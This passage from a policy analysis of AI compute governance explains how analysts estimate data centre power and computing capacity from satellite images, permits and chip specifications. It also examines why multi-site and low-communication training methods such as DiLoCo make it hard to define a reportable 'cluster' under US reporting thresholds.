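The type of chip makes a larger difference. The following table shows roughly what 100 megawatts of IT power can support, without counting sparsity.

| Hardware | Chips | FLOP/s at 16 bits | FLOP/s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 69,000 | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 46,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |
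| Vera Rubin | 40,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 × 10²⁰ |

The Blackwell row is scaled down from the first cluster at Colossus 2, which has 110,000 processors and 239 megawatts of IT power. The last row is Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt "AI factory" made of Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, the successors to its Blackwell racks. If Nvidia's 100 megawatts includes cooling, the actual improvement is larger than the table shows.

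The size of the improvement also depends on precision. Between the H100 and Vera Rubin, computing per megawatt rises 2.4 times at 16 bits and about 5 times at 8 bits. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin chip is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 chip at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16.

A threshold set in megawatts covers more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 16-bit precision, a cluster of H100s needed about 147 megawatts of IT power to reach it, while a Blackwell cluster needs about 87 and a Vera Rubin cluster about 62. At 8-bit precision, Vera Rubin needs only 14. A site just under the 100-megawatt threshold in US electricity legislation could therefore hold a cluster of Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips that is reportable at 16-bit precision, but not one of H100s.

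Pilz and colleagues found that computing performance per watt among leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and early 2025, almost entirely because owners adopted more efficient chips. At that rate, the computing that fits under a fixed power threshold doubles in a little under two and a half years. To keep a 100-megawatt threshold covering the same amount of computing, a legislature would have to lower it to 50 megawatts in that time and to about 23 megawatts after five years.

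Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that newer buildings on Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, have more computing capacity for the same power. It lists five buildings, each with 79 megawatts of IT power, of which three are running and two are expected in 2028. The first, which opened in April 2024, is estimated to hold the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. The second, from November 2024, adds 48,000, and the third, from June 2026, adds 111,000. The last two are projected to add about 300,000 and 400,000. An energy regulator would record five equal additions to the load, although the fifth building would have about ten times the computing capacity of the first. Epoch AI infers the chips in these buildings from Google's likely purchases, so the individual numbers are uncertain.

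### Estimating a site from the outside

Epoch AI has tested how much an outsider can learn with this method. Its database covered 13 American sites at its launch in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database now covers 99 sites worldwide, which Epoch AI estimates hold 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

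Researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements or satellite images. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Knowing a company's designs also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images for cleared land and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

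Permits add details that images can't supply. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, which gives their number and size. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their combined capacity suggests its peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable, because the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity than their peak load.

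The central step uses cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the capacity to remove heat indicates the power inside. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity varies with the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. A researcher identifies the type of cooler in a high-resolution image, counts the units and applies

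IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE then gives facility power.

In one image of Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the water flow stated in a permit. This confirms the cooling estimate, but cooling capacity doesn't directly measure computing power. Epoch AI says the towers belong to one building, and lists each Omaha building at 79 megawatts of IT power. Spare cooling units, which operators install in case others fail, might explain part of the difference.

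Satellite images also help to show whether a building is running. In March 2026, images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia showed water vapour above one building's cooling towers but none above another's, where a crane was still standing. By May, the second building had cars parked in front and coloured streaks on its fans, which appear when the blades are turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts it as operational from that month.

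When an owner discloses its chip count, the researchers calculate power from that instead, which they consider more reliable. At Colossus 2 they could use both methods. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing later implied 239 megawatts of IT power for the first cluster, which started up in October 2025. By June 2026 the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, while the chip numbers in the filing implied 946 megawatts, by Epoch AI's calculation. The outside estimates were somewhat low both times, but close enough to show that the company had carried out its planned expansion.

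### How large the errors are

Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. An estimate of 100 megawatts therefore means roughly 71 to 140 megawatts, with a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside that range. With a range this wide, an estimate may not show whether a site is above or below a 100-megawatt threshold.

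The cooling model alone could in theory be wrong by a factor of two either way, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat under different operating conditions. In practice, its results have been between 77 and 118 per cent of the available reference values. The researchers adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger initial errors, so this range is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, and the model may do worse on an unfamiliar design.

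Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the researchers applied their formula for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

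Using several sources reduces the risk. Six estimates of facility power at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147 after comparing them. Officials could do better in their own country, because they can ask the utility for the size of the connection and require the owner to declare its chips.

### Growth in power and in computing

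At the largest data centres, computing capacity has grown faster than power capacity. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. In September 2026 it found that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The power record rose from 237 megawatts at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026.

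Dividing the growth rate of computing by that of power suggests that computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites rose about 1.4 times a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for earlier machines. The agreement is partly luck, since the computing trend rests on only about ten records and the power trend on six. When Epoch AI randomly varied the computing data within its likely errors 1,000 times, the middle 90 per cent of the growth rates ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At the lowest of these rates, computing would have grown no faster than power. Chip specifications are better evidence that efficiency is improving.

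The site with the most power also does not always have the most computing capacity. In March 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, held the record for both, with 910 megawatts and the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. By late May, Meta's Prometheus had overtaken it in computing capacity, but New Carlisle still had the most power, so an official tracking only power would have missed the change.

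Neither record measures the growth of AI computing as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. The largest site also doesn't necessarily contain the largest training cluster.

### Unknown chips

A power estimate does not indicate whose chips a site contains. The following figures from Epoch AI and its pages on Omaha and Horinger describe sites as of autumn 2026.

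| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity. The Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, needs about two and a half times as much power as Abilene for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger had 18 per cent of Colossus 2's power and 7 per cent of its computing capacity in early November, when Epoch AI still put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Comparing American and Chinese sites in megawatts would therefore make the Chinese ones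 seem to have considerably more computing capacity than they do.

The table can't show how well power predicts computing capacity, because Epoch AI calculated most sites' computing capacity from their power. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a building holds, so it assumes that a company installs the chips it was buying about three months earlier and uses those chips to convert power into computing capacity. The estimate would be wrong if the company had stockpiled chips or moved its newest ones to another site. Colossus 2 provides firmer evidence because SpaceX disclosed both chips and power for its early clusters.

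Knowing who owns a data centre greatly narrows the range of chips it is likely to contain, since Amazon mostly installs Trainium and Google mostly installs its own TPUs. In a rented hall, this works only if the landlord names the tenant. Chip sales records would help because they show which types of chip a company has bought, and each site's power capacity then indicates roughly how many of those chips could run there.

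### Mixed, unfinished and half-empty sites

The power capacity of a whole campus overstates its AI computing capacity if other machines share the power supply. Industry experts told Pilz and Heim in 2023 that data centres used only for AI training were uncommon, and that AI clusters usually occupied part of a larger site. Many of the newest campuses are built mainly for AI, but mixed sites remain. If AI uses 40 of a campus's 120 megawatts, the standard calculation would give three times the true figure.

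Cooling can help distinguish AI computing from ordinary computing, because accelerators produce more heat in a given space than ordinary servers. At Horinger, Huawei began clearing land for three zones at once in October 2023. Two later had enough cooling for AI, but the third did not, so the researchers left it out. This method works when each use has its own building, but not when accelerators and ordinary servers share a hall.

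A finished building may also have empty racks. Horinger's newest building can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators and should open in 2028. Epoch AI credits it with only 76,000, because about 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district are in use. An inspector outside the building would see a full set of cooling units and could not tell how many racks were empty.

Planned power capacity is an even poorer guide. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, expects developers to build only half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that owners will actively use about 25 per cent of the planned power (*Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels*, 2026). This estimate is rough because a site that falls short of its plan will still use some power. Even so, an official who added up announcements could easily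 overestimate future capacity by a factor of two or more.

Sites already under construction also run late. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Prometheus in May. It later estimated that New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt by late March and Colossus 2 between April and June. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power in late November, so its facility power was below 1 gigawatt even with a 40 per cent overhead.

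Published totals often mix these stages. In Epoch AI's ranking from early November 2026, New Carlisle had the most current IT power, at 1,037 megawatts, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had the most planned power, at 2,263 megawatts. A useful register would record at least three numbers for each site: the power its owner has announced, the power the utility or on-site generators can deliver now, and the peak power its computers have drawn.

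AI data centres typically draw an average of only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An estimate of the number of chips based on a monthly electricity bill would therefore miss 20 to 40 per cent of them.

### Upper limits and cross-checks

Most errors in judging a site by its power capacity make it look more capable than it is. Mixed use, empty racks, delays and inefficient chips all reduce the computing that a given number of megawatts supports. Power capacity is therefore much more useful for setting an upper limit on a site's computing than for estimating the actual amount. A regulator can calculate that limit from the site's maximum power and the efficiency of the best chips on the market.

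Based on the Vera Rubin specification, a site needs about 14 megawatts of IT power to perform 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. Officials looking for single sites with that capacity could rule out anything smaller. Most of the data centres in Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate were below 10 megawatts, so screening by power would remove most of them before officials had to ask about chips. The cut-off would need regular revision because the next generation of chips will lower it.

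An upper limit on a site's computing capacity based on its power capacity is only sound if it includes every source of electricity. SpaceXAI powered Colossus 2 quickly by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. A regulator in Tennessee who looked only at the grid connection would have underestimated the site's power capacity. Batteries can also cover short peaks, although they can't sustain a training run for weeks.

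A data centre's energy use over time similarly limits how much computation it could have done. With H100s running at their full 16-bit rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 41 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the IT equipment, or about 100 at 40 per cent utilisation. The Vera Rubin specification implies about 4 gigawatt-hours at the full 8-bit rate. A data centre that had used only 1 gigawatt-hour since opening could hardly have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, whichever chips it used. One that had used 200 gigawatt-hours might have trained such a model, or might have used the electricity to answer users' questions.

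A regulator can also use power data to check an owner's declaration. Suppose a company reports 50,000 H100s at a site that draws 200 megawatts of IT power at its peak. The reported chips and their supporting equipment would account for about 73 megawatts, and the regulator could ask what used the other 127. If the site could supply only 40 megawatts, the company could not be running all the chips it reported there, and some might be in storage or at another address. Both checks use records that a utility already keeps and require no access to a customer's code or data.

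## Where a cluster ends when training spans several sites

A site's power supply limits the computing that can happen there, but a developer can train one model across several sites. An official who checks each site separately would then see several medium-sized machines instead of one large one. To count them as one cluster, a law needs a boundary that includes all the sites but not everything else on the owner's network. That boundary is hard to draw because it depends on how much data the sites must exchange, and engineers keep reducing that amount.

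### Data-parallel training step by step

Developers who train at several sites usually rely on data parallelism, as Meta does between buildings, with a complete copy of the model at each site. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Each site takes its share of a batch, the set of examples behind one update of the model.
2. Its chips run the model on those examples and calculate a gradient, which contains one number for each parameter. The number shows in which direction to adjust the parameter, and how strongly, to reduce the model's errors.
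3. The sites send one another their gradients and average them.
4. Each site adjusts its copy by the same average, so that all the copies match again.

If the sites skipped the third step, the developer would end up with several different models, each trained on part of the data. The exchange is large because it includes a number for every parameter, and in ordinary training the next batch cannot start until it finishes.

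### How long an exchange takes

If the model has a trillion parameters and the sites send each gradient value as a 16-bit number, one set of gradients is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it once takes 40 seconds at 400 Gbit/s, the speed of a single network link on an H100 server, and 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits per second (Tbit/s).

Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre takes about 5 microseconds. Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. A signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them, and longer if the cable doesn't follow a direct route. Adding 5.6 milliseconds lengthens the 0.16-second exchange by less than 4 per cent, so for a model of this size bandwidth matters far more than distance.

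A training step usually takes seconds, so a forty-second exchange after each one is a long delay. It would hardly matter if the chips computed for an hour between exchanges. A developer can lengthen the steps by using larger batches, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra examples barely improve the gradient and most of the additional computing is wasted.

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov estimate the length of a training step for a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the size of the largest run at the time. They extrapolate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published research. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens would then take about 1.8 million steps, and finishing in 100 days would leave just under 5 seconds for each step.

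If each step took 5 seconds of computation, the chips training the trillion-parameter model would be idle for 40 of every 45 seconds while data crossed a 400 Gbit/s link. At 100 Tbit/s, they would be idle about 3 per cent of the time. Developers can shorten the wait by sending the gradients for some layers of the model while the chips are still working on others.

### What it costs to link distant sites

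Sevilla and Troynikov design a network for their imaginary run. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre joins 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites have 10 gigawatts of facility power. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so one set of gradients is about 1.15 petabits. They choose links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Each exchange of gradients takes about 190 milliseconds to send, plus 24 milliseconds of delay along the ring.

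The network would cost an estimated $410 million, with $290 million for burying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centres, not counting another $150 billion for the racks of chips. Training would take at most 5 per cent longer than at one site.

Actual spending may be much higher than the estimate, which leaves out the work of getting permits in many states and assumes a typical price for laying cable. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth over $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Those deals may cover many more routes than one training run needs. Even $10 billion would be about 4 per cent of the $240 billion for the buildings and racks in Epoch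 AI's example, so cost is unlikely to keep the largest developers at one site.

### Methods that exchange less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in 2023. Each site trains on its own for a number of steps, H, and only then reports how far its parameters have moved. The average movement is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m),

where M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared set of parameters before the H steps and θ_m is site m's set after them. A second optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. It also carries over some of the momentum of earlier updates, which gives better models than simply averaging the copies. Total traffic falls by a factor of H.

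For the trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps, sending every gradient while the next step runs would require a steady 3,200 Gbit/s in each direction. Exchanging updates once every 100 steps lowers the average to 32 Gbit/s. Plain DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst, so Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times. It also shortens each value from 16 bits to 4, which would lower the average to 8 Gbit/s.

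Both methods still make all the sites wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes that wait. A central program running on ordinary processors holds the shared model. It collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A site that breaks down picks up the current version when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, a system of eight independent groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips.

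Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods. In the paper's simulations of training across eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s of bandwidth and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s.

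### What the savings cost in quality

The performance losses in published tests are small. Douillard and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, once conventionally and once with Decoupled DiLoCo, without simulated failures. Conventional training averaged 70.1 per cent on text tests and 58.7 per cent on image tests, and Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 and 58.8 per cent.

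How sites combine their results can matter more than how often they do so. In an experiment that mixed fast and slow chips, merging each site's results as soon as they arrived lowered the average score on image tests from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for results from more sites before merging brought the score back up to 37.0.

*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares different intervals between exchanges when training a small language model, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With two machines, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 34.1 and required about 200,000 gigabytes of total traffic. Exchanging every 128 steps gave a perplexity of 35.4 with 94 gigabytes of traffic, and every 512 steps gave 36.4 with 24 gigabytes. With four machines, exchanging every 128 steps gave a better result than ordinary training,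 so some of these differences may be chance.

Sites can also send less data by using fewer bits for each value. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites exchanging updates over 1,000 kilometres of fibre. On a small task, using 5 bits per value raised the final error by 0.4 per cent. Losing 2 per cent of the exchanges raised it by about 0.8 per cent, which is within the margin of error. At 5 bits, one wavelength of light in one fibre could carry about 158 billion values per second, so a trillion-parameter update would take a little over 6 seconds. But the network in this task had only 22,000 parameters, and Reddy notes that nobody has yet measured how precise updates must be late in a language model's training.

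All these experiments are small compared with the training runs of the companies that a cluster rule is meant to cover. The 5-billion-parameter run works out at about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. There is some reason to expect the methods to work at larger scales. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo's performance improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and surpassed it in certain settings. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a version for models above 100 billion parameters. However, developers have already trained leading models across more than one site using conventional methods over fast links.

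### Multi-site training in practice

Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Google trained its first Gemini model, released in December 2023, across "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, which quotes him, each group of 4,096 TPUs held a copy of the model, and the groups exchanged gradients within and between data centres. Lockwood also reports that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters to train GPT-4.5.

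Google again used synchronous data-parallel training for *Gemini 2.5* (2025), this time on pods of 8,960 TPUs each in several data centres. Google's report gives neither the number of pods nor the distance between the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that there were 2 to 20 pods and suspects that they were in two to four buildings near one another, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. If so, Google counts as several data centres what Epoch AI counts as one. The longest distance in these accounts is 1,000 kilometres, between two data centres where Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in a May 2025 test.

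Microsoft has made the most explicit claims about training across long distances. It calls its largest AI sites Fairwater, and the second, in Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each GPU there has an 800 Gbit/s connection to the site's other GPUs. A dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), links Atlanta to the first Fairwater site in Wisconsin, older AI supercomputers and Microsoft's other data centres. The company said in May 2025 that this network carries up to 400 Tbit/s, enough to send the gradients of the trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds.

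Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, calls the result a "virtual supercomputer" in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, with a network of sites supporting one job. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in the same article that developers will need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft has trained at both sites. The company finished its first Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026), seven months after announcing the link. The network exists, but there is little public evidence that Microsoft has used it to train a leading model in both states at once.

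In 2026, Google Cloud announced a network called Virgo that can connect 134,000 of its newest TPUs in one data centre, and more than a million at several sites, "into a training cluster". Arjun Singh, a Google engineer, calls the approach "campus-as-a-computer" and says it is needed because training now takes more power and space than one data centre can supply. The announcement describes what the network can do and isn't evidence that Google has run one job on a million chips. But Google now uses the word "cluster" for machines at different sites, which Biden's order excluded from its definition.

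### What 300 Gbit/s could mean

The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal raised the network threshold in Biden's order to 300 Gbit/s. Like the order, it left unclear whether the threshold applied to a link, a machine or a whole connection between sites.

If the test applies to each link, H100 servers pass, and so do the 800 Gbit/s connections at Fairwater. Long-distance fibre also passes, because Epoch AI gives 800 Gbit/s as the industry standard for one channel, and a pair of fibres can carry 64. The test therefore wouldn't separate one site from another.

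If the figure applies to each machine, the links on a server count together. An older server with eight links of 200 Gbit/s has 1,600 Gbit/s in total and would pass, although it would fail if each link were tested separately. This reading is much harder to apply between sites, where thousands of machines share the long-distance fibre. Suppose Microsoft devoted all 400 Tbit/s of its AI WAN to a site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72. If each rack counts as a machine, its share would be 288 Gbit/s, just below the threshold. If each of the 18 separate four-GPU computers in a rack counts as a machine, its share would be only 16 Gbit/s.

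If the 300 Gbit/s figure applies to the total bandwidth between two groups of machines, a single modern channel is enough to join two sites. At that rate, however, each exchange for the trillion-parameter model would take 53 seconds, far too long for ordinary training with 5-second steps.

The readings classify the same systems differently:

| System | Each link | Each machine | Total between groups |
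|---|---|---|---|
| A hall of older servers with eight 200 Gbit/s links each | Not connected | Connected | Connected |
| Two sites with 100,000 GPUs each, sharing 400 Tbit/s | Connected | Not connected | Connected |
| Two sites with one 5 Gbit/s link | Not connected | Not connected | Not connected |

The sites in the last row can still train a model together, since Google's 12-billion-parameter run used no more than 5 Gbit/s. A lower threshold would include them, but it would also group many machines that nobody intends to use together. The bandwidth a run needs depends on the size of the model, the length of the steps and the training method. The trillion-parameter model could need anywhere from 8 to 3,200 Gbit/s. In Douillard's simulation, even conventional training across eight data centres stayed below 300 Gbit/s.

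MIRI's draft treaty uses bandwidth but also covers chips that are networked to perform work together at any speed, which would include the low-communication methods. To apply that wording, however, an inspector would have to know what the machines were doing, and a bandwidth figure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

A law could instead define the edge of a cluster as the point where bandwidth drops sharply. According to Google Cloud, Virgo provides up to 47 petabits per second among the 134,000 TPUs in one data centre. That is over 100 times the capacity of Microsoft's AI WAN, so the edge of a site is still a real boundary in the network. This boundary may not last, because the links in Epoch AI's design carry 6 petabits per second between sites and add less than 1 per cent to the cost of construction.

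### Whether a backbone joins a whole fleet

Read literally, Commerce's test could treat a long chain of data centres as one cluster. A large cloud company connects its data centres by a private backbone, and one 400 Gbit/s link at each step is enough if the threshold applies to single links. Microsoft says its AI WAN connects the Fairwater sites, earlier supercomputers and the wider Azure cloud network, so every Microsoft data centre with a fast enough link could belong to the same cluster. Undersea cables would extend the cluster to other continents, and a fast link to another company would add that company's data centres.

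The company would then have one enormous cluster to report, with no meaningful location. Its total computing power would include machines that nobody could assign to a single training job. The rule would also cover some companies that own only small, scattered groups of chips, because their combined machines would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second.

The proposed rule's wording counts against this reading, because it requires connection by "data center networking", which suggests the network inside a data centre. Commerce weakened that argument by writing only "networking" in its explanation of the rule, published in the same Federal Register notice. Biden's order also counts against the reading, because it called for the location of the clusters and the computing power of "each cluster", which makes little sense if a company can have only one.

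The reporting duty would apply to anyone who acquires a computing cluster "that has a set of machines transitively connected" at the required speed. This connection test decides which clusters an owner must report, but the owner needs to know what a cluster is before applying it. The proposal defines a "large-scale computing cluster" as a cluster that meets the thresholds but never defines "cluster". A court would probably use the ordinary meaning, machines that can work on one job, and reject the worldwide reading. It would still have to decide whether the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are one cluster or two.

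A rule might settle some cases by counting only links that the owner reserves for AI training. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes Microsoft's AI WAN as built for AI work and not shared with general cloud traffic, so the rule would treat the Fairwater sites as one cluster and leave out most of the backbone. But Microsoft also uses the AI WAN to send different jobs to different sites, so a dedicated link doesn't prove that the machines at each end train together.

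Chains also make the count sensitive to small changes. Suppose two halls with 60,000 H100s each are joined by a 200 Gbit/s link. Each hall performs 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, which is below the threshold. If the owner upgraded the link to 400 Gbit/s, the two halls could become a single reportable cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, even though the owner had bought no chips and the new link might still be too slow for ordinary training.

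Decoupled training causes another problem, because the machines working on a job can change from day to day. Douillard and colleagues simulated runs that started with four groups of chips and borrowed up to 12 more whenever they were free. With all 12, training took 38 per cent less time. An owner filing a quarterly report could give the size of that system as four groups, 16 groups or an average. The method also reduces the need for a fast network within a site. A builder could therefore omit the fast link between two halls on the same campus. Under a strict bandwidth test, the halls would count as two clusters even though they train one model.

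### What a co-location condition leaves out

A co-location condition avoids the backbone problem, because machines in different places do not count as one cluster even if a chain of cables connects them. But it would also split any single system that spans several sites. Under the condition in Biden's order, the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites would not count as one cluster, however fast the link between them.

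How much this matters depends on the size of each site compared with the threshold. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, even a 300-megawatt site has room for about 1,530 racks, which together perform 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits. Each of the 23 sites would exceed the order's threshold on its own, so the government would receive 23 reports of separate clusters. Nothing in the definition would show that the owner could use them as one machine with a total of about 2 × 10²² operations per second.

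Smaller sites could go unreported. Gemini 2.5 may be an example. Epoch AI estimates that each TPU performs 918 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 8.2 × 10¹⁸ for a pod. Twenty pods, the top of Epoch AI's range, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹ per building if they were divided equally among four buildings. The whole system would exceed the threshold, but no building would reach it if each counted as a separate data centre. Treating a campus as one data centre would solve the problem if the buildings stood on one site, as Epoch AI suspects, but not if they were in different states.

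One remedy is to keep the co-location condition for counting and require owners to report connections separately. Each site would appear once, at a specific address, and the owner would list its fast links to the owner's other sites and state whether the owner's software can run one job across them. Officials could then add up the sites relevant to a given question. This works less well for the low-communication methods, which can use an ordinary connection that the owner would have no reason to list.

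### Whether the largest runs will stay on one site

The boundary problem would be much less serious if developers kept their largest runs on one campus, and they have good reasons to. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites where they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, and using several sites requires several sets of permits and more complicated software. Unlike a scattered system, a single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Reddy writes that developers normally train large models in one data centre.

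Recent construction supports this view. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI expected individual sites to reach up to about a gigawatt, and Colossus 2 had passed that by autumn 2026, with 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. Crusoe, a data centre developer, says it has designed a site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. If the record for a single site kept doubling every ten months, as it has since 2024, it would pass 4 gigawatts in early 2028.

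Power is the main reason to doubt that the largest training runs can stay at one site. Epoch AI forecasts that these runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, and the sites companies had announced at the time of the forecast could support only the lower end of that range. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 to need 9 gigawatts and identify training at several locations as a way around the power limit. In the United States, requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity power lines carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. A developer that wants 10 gigawatts soon may find it easier to get that power at several sites than at one.

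Gemini 2.5 shows that a shortage of power on one site isn't the only reason to spread a training run. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the run drew about 40 megawatts, which a single large site could have supplied. Google may have spread it because it had free chips in several buildings. If those buildings were neighbours, the run is evidence against treating a building as the cluster's boundary, but little evidence about whether to use the campus instead.

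Developers also now use more of their computing to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on the results. Much of this work involves running independent copies of the model, which requires far less communication than the first stage of training. A company could therefore keep the first stage on one campus and do much of the remaining work elsewhere. The one-site argument would still hold for the first stage, but a report on that site's cluster would cover only part of the computing used to make the model.

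The most dispersed projects train models over the public internet on many people's machines. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used for these runs is growing about 20-fold a year, but considers them unlikely to match the leading companies' computing power this decade. For now, the multi-site systems that matter most to a regulator belong to a few large companies, whose sites are already hard to hide. Officials can find the buildings but need the owner's help to learn which ones work together.

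## How the unit of counting changes published comparisons

Researchers who compare countries' AI computing power can't make owners explain which of their sites work together, so they count what they can find in public sources, such as buildings, cloud regions, benchmark scores or announced chips. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. One count of places with AI chips puts China ahead of the United States, while a comparison of the chips' computing power puts the United States about five times ahead. Banks, newspapers and international bodies quote both kinds of figure as measures of national AI power.

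### Why one dataset counts campuses

The most detailed public count of AI clusters is the dataset that Pilz and colleagues built for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They considered four boundaries for a single machine:

- one building
- one campus
- a fixed distance, such as 2 or 5 miles
- no distance limit, so that any system able to train a large model counts as one machine

They chose the campus as the unit of counting after ruling out three alternatives. They rejected the building because a well-connected machine can extend over several, and they couldn't apply a fixed distance because they didn't know exactly where most of the systems were. Having no distance limit comes closest to what a policymaker wants to know, but it requires network details that owners almost never publish.

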